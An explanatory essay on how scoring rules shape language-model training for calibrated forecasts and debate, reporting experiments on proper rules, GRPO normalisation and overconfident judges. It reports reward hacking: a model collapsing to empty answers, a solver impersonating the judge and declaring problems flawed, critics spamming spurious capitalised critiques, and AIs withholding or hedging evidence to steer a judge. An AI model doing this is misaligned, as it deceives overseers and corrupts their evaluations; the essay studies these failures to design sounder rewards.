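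A bounded score doesn't help if there is no bonus for correct answers. When researchers took a model already trained for correctness and continued training it on the quadratic score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. When they instead applied the reward only to the text where the model assesses its answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, with a calibration error of 0.08.

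The choice of rule also mattered less when one model wrote the answers and another assessed them. The researchers trained separate classifiers to predict whether the model trained for correctness was right. On HotpotQA, the calibration error was 0.07 for a classifier trained on the logarithmic score and 0.09 for one trained on the quadratic score. On mathematics, it was 0.10 for both. On unfamiliar tests, the logarithmic classifier did better after training on HotpotQA, and the quadratic one after training on mathematics.

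Like these classifiers, a judge grades answers that someone else wrote, so she can't improve her score by making them worse. The incentive to give bad answers is therefore no reason to avoid grading judges by the logarithmic score. That incentive becomes a problem when the AI chooses the answer and its reward is the score of the judge's belief. If the judge gives an absurd answer a 2% chance of being correct, the AI earns −0.02 for writing it. An honest attempt that leaves a calibrated judge at 50% earns −0.19 on average, even with a bonus of 1 for being correct.

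### Putting a floor under the logarithm

Developers usually avoid infinite penalties by setting a floor on the probabilities they score. *AlphaBet*, which trained forecasting agents, set the floor at 0.1%. Any lower probability on the actual outcome counted as 0.1%, so the worst possible score was ln 0.001 ≈ −6.91.

They also proved that this floor makes the rule improper. Suppose an agent believes that an event has a 0.05% chance. It scores −6.91 if the event happens, whether it reported 0.05% or 0%. If the event doesn't happen, the honest report scores ln 0.9995, which is slightly below zero, while a report of 0% scores exactly zero. Claiming certainty is therefore never worse and almost always a little better. For any belief δ below the floor, the expected gain from reporting 0% is

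−(1 − δ) ln(1 − δ),

which is always positive.

The distortion extends a little beyond the floor. Reporting 0% brings an average penalty of 6.91δ, while an honest report brings one of about δ(1 + ln(1/δ)) when δ is small. Claiming certainty therefore brings a lower penalty whenever δ is less than about e times the floor, or 0.27% here. This hardly matters in practice, but a higher floor can do real damage. If a developer wanted gentler penalties and set the floor at 5%, anyone more than about 87% sure would do best to report 100%.

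*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* instead clips the forecast itself in its experiments. It raises any probability below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowers any above 99.9% to 99.9%, then applies the rule. A report of 100% therefore scores the same as one of 99.9%, whatever the outcome. An agent that believes 99.95% can't gain by exaggerating, and an agent whose belief lies between those limits still does best by reporting exactly what it believes. On yes-or-no questions, clipping the forecast thus keeps the rule proper, though no longer strictly proper at the two ends.

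Both methods remove almost all of the reward for telling very small probabilities apart, such as a risk of one in a thousand from a risk of one in a million.

A finite worst score also makes it possible to penalise unusable output consistently. The same researchers gave unreadable forecasts a logarithmic reward of −8, just below the worst score a readable forecast could get.

### Whether severe penalties help

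The logarithmic score's severity is useful when people will act on extreme probabilities. Suppose a model believes that a system has a 1% chance of failing but reports 0.01%. The misreport lowers its expected score by 0.036 under the logarithmic rule and by 0.0001 under the quadratic rule. Someone deciding whether to install a backup would care a great deal whether the risk was 1% or 0.01%, and only the logarithmic rule gives the model much incentive to report it accurately.

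Greenberg (2018), who had helped build an app that teaches people to make calibrated forecasts, argues for a finite lower bound on scores in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*. If one terrible prediction can lose a user more points than they can ever win back, they may lose the motivation to continue. One or two such predictions can also dominate a comparison between forecasters, so it takes many more predictions to tell who is better. Greenberg was willing to give up properness when it made scores harder to learn from.

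The statistical problem affects models too, although they don't get discouraged. Suppose a model makes eight forecasts of an event that then happens. Seven are between 60% and 80%, and one is 0.1%. Under the logarithmic score, the difference in score between forecasts of 70% and 0.1% is 23 times as large as the difference between 60% and 80%. Under the quadratic score, it is about 8 times as large. The logarithmic score therefore makes training focus more on avoiding the 0.1% forecast and less on choosing between 60% and 80%. That may be the right priority, but it makes each update depend more on whether the sample happens to include a rare mistake.

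*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* reports the most direct comparison. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. Everything was the same in each run except the scoring rule. Two of the five rules came from the beta family, with Beta(2,8) putting most weight on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%. In these results, a lower Brier score and a higher logarithmic score are better:

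| Training rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Quadratic | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 |

The logarithmic and quadratic models each did best on the measure they had trained on. But their Brier scores differed by only 0.0005, while both improved on the original model by about 0.021. The researchers ran most conditions only once. When they repeated the logarithmic and quadratic runs with three random seeds, small differences in overall performance changed from seed to seed. The models differed more consistently in the kind of error they made. By a statistical estimate, the quadratic model's forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, and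 the logarithmic model's contained less random noise.

Beta(8,8) did worst of the five rules on every measure in the table. Its rewards barely distinguish between probabilities far from 50%, and only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many good forecasts should have been well below 50%. This fits the earlier concern that a strictly proper rule can make the reward for honesty too small to notice over part of the scale. Unequal computing may also have contributed, since the Beta(8,8) model wrote about seven times as much text per answer as the spherical one. The researchers also used the same training settings for every rule, and these may have suited some better than others. They clipped all forecasts, so the experiment didn't test an unbounded logarithmic score.

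*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found little difference between rules, but it is weaker evidence about training because the researchers didn't train their models. Each model played 50 rounds of a quiz, stating a confidence each time and receiving a score, and then saw a record of its results before answering new questions. Under the logarithmic rule, a model that stated 99% confidence won 60 points if it was right and lost 187 if it was wrong. The alternative was a linear rule with equal gains and losses. Across two models and two tests, the average difference in calibration error between the rules was 0.011, within the normal variation between runs.

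Fang and colleagues describe the linear rule as strictly proper, but, like the linear score discussed earlier, it gives anyone who is more than 50% sure a reason to state the highest confidence allowed. Despite this incentive, the models didn't become much more overconfident. The points may have had little effect because the record also stated after each round whether the models were overconfident. The result shows that the rule matters little when a model reads its scores as advice, but not what would happen if training strengthened whatever behavior earned the most points.

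### Dividing rewards by their spread

Even a carefully chosen proper rule can lose its effect inside the training algorithm. GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from each response's reward and usually divides the result by the standard deviation. The subtraction only makes the average update slightly smaller, because each response counts towards its own average, but the division changes the update's direction.

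Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 80%, and half of a model's sampled forecasts are 75% and half are 85%. Under the logarithmic rule, the 85% forecasts score 0.125 higher than the 75% forecasts if the event happens and 0.511 lower if it doesn't. The event happens 80% of the time, so the expected gain of 0.100 and the expected loss of 0.102 nearly cancel, as they should when both forecasts are five points off.

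After the division, the higher-scoring forecasts in the group always get +1 and the others get −1, so the large loss counts no more than the small gain. The 85% forecasts score higher 80% of the time, so training pushes the model towards 85%. The same then happens between 85% and 95%, and the forecasts keep moving towards certainty.

This doesn't depend on the logarithm. When the sampled forecasts are close together, the division cancels the size of the score's slope, just as it does for persuasion rewards, and leaves only its sign, which is positive if the event happens and negative if it doesn't. If the event's true chance is q, the average push towards higher forecasts is proportional to

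q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

This is the slope of the linear score, under which the best report is always 0 or 1. The division therefore makes any smooth proper rule close to the linear score.

*AlphaBet* credits Bereket and Leskovec (2025) with showing that the division can cause overconfidence on yes-or-no questions, and extends the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. With large groups, the model learns as if each outcome's true probability had been divided by the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome happens, and the results rescaled to add up to 1. Depending on those standard deviations, forecasts can become too extreme, too flat or wrong in some other way.

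The *AlphaBet* researchers tested this by training the same model, GLM-4.5-Air, with and without the division. Many of their questions had more than two possible outcomes, so these Brier scores run from 0 to 2:

| Training rule | Division by spread | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 |
| Quadratic | No | 0.673 | −1.515 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 |
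| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 |

The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse than no training. The forecasts became too extreme, but the model picked the right outcome about as often as before, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. In the quadratic run, some of the damage came from unreadable forecasts, which numbered 121 out of 3,188, compared with 3 without the division. The logarithmic runs had about as many unreadable forecasts with the division as without it, so unreadable forecasts don't explain the damage there.

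Whether to divide mattered far more than which of the two rules was used. Without the division, the quadratic model did slightly better even on the logarithmic score. The reverse happened with GPT-OSS-120B, so neither result is a reliable guide to which rule a developer should use.

This problem should carry over to accuracy rewards based on a judge's belief, because the algorithm uses only the rewards, regardless of who stated the probability. If some of an AI's explanations leave the judge at 75% and others at 85%, the division favours the latter, even when 80% would be right. A developer who adopts a proper rule to keep the judge well informed could still train the AI to make the judge overconfident by leaving the division on, as it commonly is by default.

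### Rewards with no upper limit

Many training methods also penalise a model for drifting from its starting point. The researchers who compared the five rules left this penalty out because it makes the model trade forecast quality against staying close to its old behaviour. If the evidence supports 80% but the original model would have said 60%, the best compromise can lie in between. The RLCR and *AlphaBet* researchers left it out too.

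When developers do use the penalty, a reward without an upper limit can overwhelm it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raised this objection to using the log-odds of a preference as the reward. With a penalty of strength γ, the best possible model scales each response's probability by e^(reward/γ). The table compares a response that people usually prefer to a reference with one that they prefer half the time. It shows how many times more the model favours the first response than it did before training:

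| Chance of being preferred | Log-odds, γ = 1 | Log-odds, γ = 5 | Probability, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 2.5 | 134 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 6.3 | 148 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 16 | 148 |

With the plain probability, the factor cannot exceed about 148 at this penalty strength. With log-odds, a stronger penalty slows the factor's growth but doesn't limit it. If the preference is unanimous, the log-odds are infinite, and the trained model stops giving the other response, however strong the penalty is. A reward model fitted to a limited number of comparisons will usually give finite estimates, which makes the problem less extreme in practice.

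Later work offers several ways around it. The log-sigmoid reward of Wang and colleagues can't rise above zero, so it levels off when a response is almost certain to win. The plain probability, which did best in the tests by Fu and colleagues, is bounded above and below. Leaving out the penalty, as the forecasting researchers did, gives a large reward nothing to overwhelm, but it also removes what keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Even so, a penalty wouldn't reliably prevent reward hacking. The RLCR researchers think that one might have slowed the collapse into empty answers, but that the pressure towards it would have remained.

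A persuasion reward based on a judge's log-odds has the same weakness. When a developer reads a model judge's belief from its token probabilities, that belief can reach values such as 99.9999%. Raising it from 99% to 99.9999% earns the AI 9.2, as much as raising it from 1% to 99%. Clipping the belief to between 1% and 99% removes that incentive. Clipping can't make the reward improper, because a persuasion reward isn't proper to begin with. But it also removes any reward for improving a case that the judge rates below 1%, where the logarithmic and log-odds rewards would otherwise give a losing debater the strongest incentive to try.

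Limits on the reward also matter to a developer who deducts a fixed amount whenever the judge catches a lie. Under the plain probability, no lie can gain more than 1, so a deduction of 1 is enough if the judge catches every lie, and a deduction of 2 is enough if she catches half. Under log-odds, a lie that lifts the judge from 1% to 10% gains 2.4, and because the gain has no upper limit, no fixed deduction is enough for every lie. Clipping her belief to between 1% and 99% caps the gain at 9.2 under log-odds and 4.6 under the logarithm, so a large enough fixed deduction can again offset the gain from any lie.

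## What an overconfident judge does to each reward

Clipping the judge's belief also limits the damage from a more ordinary fault, overconfidence. Human and model judges often assign 99% probability when the evidence supports much less. This changes what every reward encourages, even if the AI never tries to exploit it.

### A simple model of overconfidence

Let q be the probability that the evidence in front of the judge really warrants. The model multiplies the log-odds of q by a constant k to get the judge's stated probability p:

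ln(p/(1 − p)) = k · ln(q/(1 − q)).

A judge with k = 1 is calibrated, and one with k below 1 is underconfident. A judge with k = 3 is overconfident because she cubes the odds that the evidence warrants. When the evidence warrants 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, she believes 98.5%, or odds of 64 to 1. When it warrants 20%, she believes 1.5%, and when it warrants 50%, she correctly believes 50%.

*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) uses a more general formula that also adds a constant to the log-odds. The constant can represent a judge's tendency to lean towards whatever she hears, as when an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

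Real judges don't have a single k. In Michael and colleagues' debate experiments, human judges were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident. If their typical report in that range was 98%, their k there was about 2. Below 90%, they were underconfident. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found a different pattern in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. In a controlled experiment and in betting and financial market data, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. A constant k simplifies the calculations, so the results below show the direction of each effect better than its size.

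### What a persuasion reward pays for

With an overconfident judge, one unit of evidence moves the stated log-odds by k units. The AI's earnings per unit of evidence become

k · f′(p) · p(1 − p).

The table shows these earnings for a calibrated judge, followed by those for a judge with k = 3:

| Reward | Evidence warrants 20% | Evidence warrants 50% | Evidence warrants 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.16 → 0.045 | 0.25 → 0.75 | 0.16 → 0.045 |
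| Logarithmic | 0.80 → 2.95 | 0.50 → 1.50 | 0.20 → 0.046 |
| Quadratic | 0.26 → 0.089 | 0.25 → 0.75 | 0.064 → 0.0014 |
| Log-odds | 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 | 1 → 3 |

Under the plain probability, an overconfident judge strengthens the training signal when the evidence warrants a probability between about 30% and 70%. Outside that range she weakens it, because she is already so near 0 or 1 that a little more evidence hardly moves her. Large reversals still earn a high reward. Turning a 20% case into an 80% case earns 0.97, compared with 0.60 from a calibrated judge. The plain probability thus comes to resemble the bare verdict, which rewards only crossing 50%. Overconfidence doesn't change the verdict reward, since multiplying log-odds by k never moves a judge across 50%.

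With a logarithmic reward, an overconfident judge strengthens the losing debater's incentive to add evidence and weakens the winner's. For a debater whose answer deserves 20%, overconfidence lowers the reward from −1.61 to −4.17 but raises the gain per unit of evidence from 0.80 to 2.95. The opponent's gain per unit falls from 0.20 to 0.046. The losing debater's incentive therefore rises from four times the winner's to 64 times. In general, this ratio equals the judge's odds in favor of the winner.

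Log-odds rewards triple on every question, so the balance between questions stays the same. But if the total reward also includes another term, such as a length penalty, that term counts for a third as much as the developer intended. Dividing the log-odds reward by 3 fixes this exactly, provided that k is the same on every question.

Overconfidence also changes the AI's incentive to run tests. If the AI's reward is the probability a calibrated judge assigns to its answer, the AI is indifferent to a test whose result it can't predict. But suppose an answer deserves 70% and an overconfident judge puts it at 93%. A test equally likely to bring the warranted probability to 50% or 90% would leave the judge at 50% or 99.9%. Her average belief would fall to 75%, so running the test would lower the AI's expected reward by 0.18. An AI whose answer deserves 30% would gain 0.18 from a test equally likely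 to bring the warranted probability to 50% or 10%. In a debate, the leader would therefore want to stop while the judge is too sure, and the trailing debater would want to keep going.

The logarithmic reward discourages open-ended tests even when the judge is calibrated. If a test could move the warranted probability from 50% to either 20% or 80%, running it lowers the AI's reward by 0.22 on average with a calibrated judge, and by 1.40 with an overconfident judge (k = 3).

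Arnesen and colleagues' judge gave probabilities clustered near 0 and 1 before they fine-tuned it, and they compared rewards only afterward. They found that the plain probability narrowly beat the logarithm and log-odds, but they tested this with a well-calibrated judge, and the ranking could be different with an overconfident one.

### What an accuracy reward loses

An accuracy reward charges the AI for the judge's overconfidence. Consider a judge who is right 88% of the time. The table gives the expected natural-log and quadratic scores lost by stating more than 88%:

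| Judge says | Logarithmic loss | Quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.195 | 0.0121 |
| 99.9% | 0.463 | 0.0142 |
| 99.99% | 0.738 | 0.0144 |

Under the logarithmic score, each nine the judge adds to her confidence, as in going from 99% to 99.9%, raises her loss by about 0.28, without limit. Her quadratic loss never exceeds 0.0144, and she already incurs most of that at 99%. An AI that brings her down from 99.9% to 99% therefore gains 0.27 under the logarithmic score and 0.002 under the quadratic score.

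The logarithmic reward can also favor an AI that withholds evidence from an overconfident judge. A calibrated judge's expected score never falls when she gets more evidence, but an overconfident judge's can. Suppose she starts at 50% and the AI could show her evidence that warrants 80% for one answer. If the AI stays silent, the reward is −0.69. If it shows the evidence and she jumps to 98.5%, the expected reward is −0.85, because one time in five she is almost certain of the wrong answer.

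The quadratic reward rises from −0.25 to −0.19 in the same case, so the AI does better to inform her. But when weaker evidence warrants only 70% confidence, she jumps to 93%, and informing her lowers the expected quadratic reward slightly, to −0.26.

### Hedging to offset the judge

An AI can keep an overconfident judge from becoming too sure without staying silent, by presenting the evidence less confidently than it deserves. Any strictly proper accuracy reward is highest when the judge ends at the AI's own belief. A judge with k = 3 reaches 80% after reading text that warrants only 61%, so an AI that is 80% sure should write as though it were 61% sure. In general, the AI should convey the log-odds of its belief divided by k. With k = 3, an AI that is 95% sure should write as though it were 73% sure, and one that is 99% sure should write as though it were 82% sure.

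The AI can understate its case by writing "somewhat more likely than not" where "probably" would be accurate. It can also leave evidence out. If three independent clues of equal strength support an answer, mentioning just one brings this judge to the correct belief. A persuasion reward has the opposite effect, since the AI always gains when she becomes more confident.

Hedging suits the judge who overreacts, but other people may read the same text. These are the losses for readers of an answer that deserves 80%:

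| Reader and text | Logarithmic loss | Quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident reader, candid text | 0.347 | 0.034 |
| Overconfident reader, hedged text | 0 | 0 |
| Calibrated reader, candid text | 0 | 0 |
| Calibrated reader, hedged text | 0.081 | 0.035 |

A reader who weighs the hedged text correctly ends with a probability of 61%, which is too low. Under the quadratic score, hedging harms her about as much as candour harms the overconfident reader, but under the logarithmic score candour does over four times as much harm as hedging.

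The choice of rule therefore determines which readers get priority. If half the readers are overconfident and half are calibrated, the best single text conveys 64% under the logarithmic rule and 68% under the quadratic rule. The 68% text serves the calibrated readers somewhat better but leaves the overconfident ones 90% confident.

Training usually uses one judge, so the AI learns to write for that judge's k. If the judge is an overconfident model and the eventual readers are careful people, the readers will get text that understates its evidence. The developer can avoid this by dividing the judge's log-odds by k before scoring them. Candid text then gets the highest reward, but any overconfident readers will end up at 98.5%. Stating a figure such as "80%" in the text might help both groups, but only if readers adopt the figure instead of exaggerating it.

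Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. An AI trained on the accuracy of such a reader's beliefs would learn to play down weak evidence and overstate strong evidence. If k were 0.5 for strong evidence, the AI would have to write as though it were 94% sure in order to bring the reader to 80%.

### Errors the AI can provoke

When a judge is steadily overconfident, its stated probability still rises whenever the warranted probability does, so any reward that increases with the stated probability still ranks the best-supported output on a given question first. But the overconfidence distorts the weighting between questions and the AI's attitude to risk.

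Reward hacking needs an error of another kind, in which the AI moves the judge without changing what the evidence warrants. The model can represent this with an extra term b that depends on how the AI writes:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = k · ln(q/(1 − q)) + b.

Suppose a trick adds 3 to the log-odds of a judge with k = 3. For an answer that deserves 20%, her belief rises from 1.5% to 24%. This raises the AI's reward by 0.22 if the reward is her probability, by 2.74 if it is the logarithm of that probability, and by 3 if it is her log-odds. For an answer that deserves 80%, the trick adds only about 0.015 to either of the first two rewards, but it adds 3 to the log-odds reward. Log-odds rewards hold up best against steady overconfidence, but they also reward a trick in full on every question. A developer has to know which of these errors is more common to judge whether log-odds is the better choice.

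Training against an opponent seems to make such tricks less rewarding. Arnesen and colleagues trained one set of models to debate and another to persuade alone, then tested both in a format where the judge read one speech for each answer and neither side could reply. At every checkpoint in the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with the debate-trained models. Since both sets were tested in the same format, the difference must have come from what the models had learned.

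### Debate training at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind recorded how these errors develop during training in their 2026 experiment. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition mathematics. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about two thirds of the problems when it tried them itself, and the researchers never updated it. These were the highest accuracies on new problems, with the solver paid its share of eight votes in the first two rows:

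| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers. This is a rough estimate because the experiment included only three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one on the true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one, and a developer with no answer key couldn't have known when to stop training.

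The solver that faced the judge alone learned to insert comments impersonating the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The solver also began using authoritative language and declaring problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. No value of k describes this, because the judge was responding to text irrelevant to the mathematics.

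The critic developed tricks too. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often conceded early in training but rarely did later, since its reward depended only on votes against the solver. Some of its critiques exposed real gaps in the reasoning, and others quibbled over the wording of the problem. Kenton and colleagues add in a post about the work that the critic used bold type and capitals, and demanded that the judge find the solution wrong because of some catastrophic flaw. The solver's accuracy collapsed in the early runs without a word limit, where the critic won almost every time.

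Limits of 50 to 150 words kept training stable. The researchers acknowledge that these limits may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

The shape of the reward may have contributed to that collapse. When a critic wins nearly every vote, a reward equal to the solver's vote share is close to 0 for both good and bad solutions. A logarithmic reward would separate a 1% chance of winning a vote from a 3% chance much more strongly, but eight votes are too few to measure the difference. With a 1% chance, the solver loses all eight votes 92% of the time.

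Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The Wells team's solver became more accurate, but its critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious critiques. Kenton and colleagues point to different starting conditions. The Wells team's model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of that team's easier problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The problems Kenton and colleagues used left more room for improvement in both solving and criticising.

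The two teams disagree less than they seem to, since both saw solvers improve and critics hack the judge, although the word limit kept the hacking in check in the DeepMind runs. The DeepMind researchers think hacking is likely in debate training unless something restricts the players.

Neither project isolates the shape of the reward. The DeepMind paper comes closest in a side experiment where the judge picked between two solutions, and the winner got 1 and the loser 0. The solver hacked this reward faster than the usual one, but the judge was also doing a different task, so the all-or-nothing reward may not be the cause. Arnesen and colleagues did vary the conversion alone, but with a judge they had already calibrated. The effect of an overconfident judge on each reward in training has therefore only been calculated, not tested.

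### Correcting the judge's probabilities

The most direct remedy for steady overconfidence is to estimate k and divide the judge's log-odds by it. If answers she is 98.5% confident in turn out to be right 80% of the time, k is ln 64 / ln 4 = 3, and dividing her log-odds by 3 returns every figure to what it would be with a calibrated judge. About a hundred checked answers are enough to tell 80% accuracy from 98.5%, since the standard error at 80% is about four points.

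The correction doesn't remove the effect of tricks. In the earlier example, a trick raised the judge's probability for an answer from 1.5% to 24%, when the answer deserved 20%. Dividing the log-odds by 3 turns that 24% into 40%, twice what the answer deserves.

Asking the judge to be more careful is a poor substitute for measuring its overconfidence. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that their original prompt, which encouraged scepticism, made judges reject many more correct answers without accepting correspondingly fewer wrong ones.

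Averaging votes removes random variation in the judge's verdicts but leaves any error that the votes share. If a trick wins each vote with probability 95%, the average will be near 95% whether there are eight votes or eight hundred.

Averaging the judge's beliefs over opposite sides helps more, because it can cancel a bias towards whoever is speaking. Arnesen and colleagues had one consultant argue for each answer in separate conversations, then averaged the judge's beliefs. Accuracy was 72%, compared with 68% for a single consultant. It rose to 75% when the judge saw both sets of speeches together, and to 77% with debate.

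Capping the probabilities roughly recalibrates them at the ends of the scale. With a cap at 95%, the judge who is right 88% of the time loses 0.038 under the logarithmic score whether she says 99% or 99.9%. Without the cap, she would lose 0.195 at 99% and 0.463 at 99.9%.

In a persuasion reward, the matching floor at 5% means a debater earns nothing for raising the judge's probability while it stays below 5%. With k = 3, a debater whose answer deserves 20% gets nothing for new evidence until the answer deserves about 27%. Recalibrating the judge's probabilities before capping them avoids most of this.

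Bounded rewards limit how much one misjudged answer can affect training, but they don't change the direction of the incentives. Under the quadratic accuracy reward, the AI still does best by hedging from 80% to 61%. Bounded persuasion rewards can also flatten too early. If a reward model exaggerates the gap between a response and its reference threefold, the probability of beating the reference soon approaches 1 and stops distinguishing good responses from better ones. Fu and colleagues average this probability over several references, which should spread the steep part of the curve over a wider range if the references differ in quality.

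### Keeping up with the AI as it changes

All these corrections rely on answers the AI has already written, so they become outdated as training changes what it writes. In their post, Kenton and colleagues conjecture that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. A developer who recalibrated the judge only once, before training, would therefore have little reason to trust the correction by the end of training.

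One response is to keep checking a random sample of recent answers and refit k or retrain the judge on them. This needs a supply of true answers and a judge that can learn quickly enough.

Guan and Hou's prover-estimator experiment in effect tested continual retraining. They updated the estimator, which states the probabilities, at every step and the prover only at every fifth. Even so, the estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. Their models were small and the answers they learned from were noisy, so a stronger judge might do better. Guan and Hou suggest updating the estimator many times for each change to the prover, and slowing the prover's learning.

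A developer who instead relies on a critic has to check that the judge uses it properly. Elasky and colleagues recommend a trial on a small set of answers with known labels. The critic should be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge should test the critic's objections for itself.

In their experiments, one small judge, gpt-oss-20B, checked the answer itself in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the answer, and in 16% when it also saw a critique. In one case, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special case for zero that wasn't in the program, and rejected the objection with high confidence.
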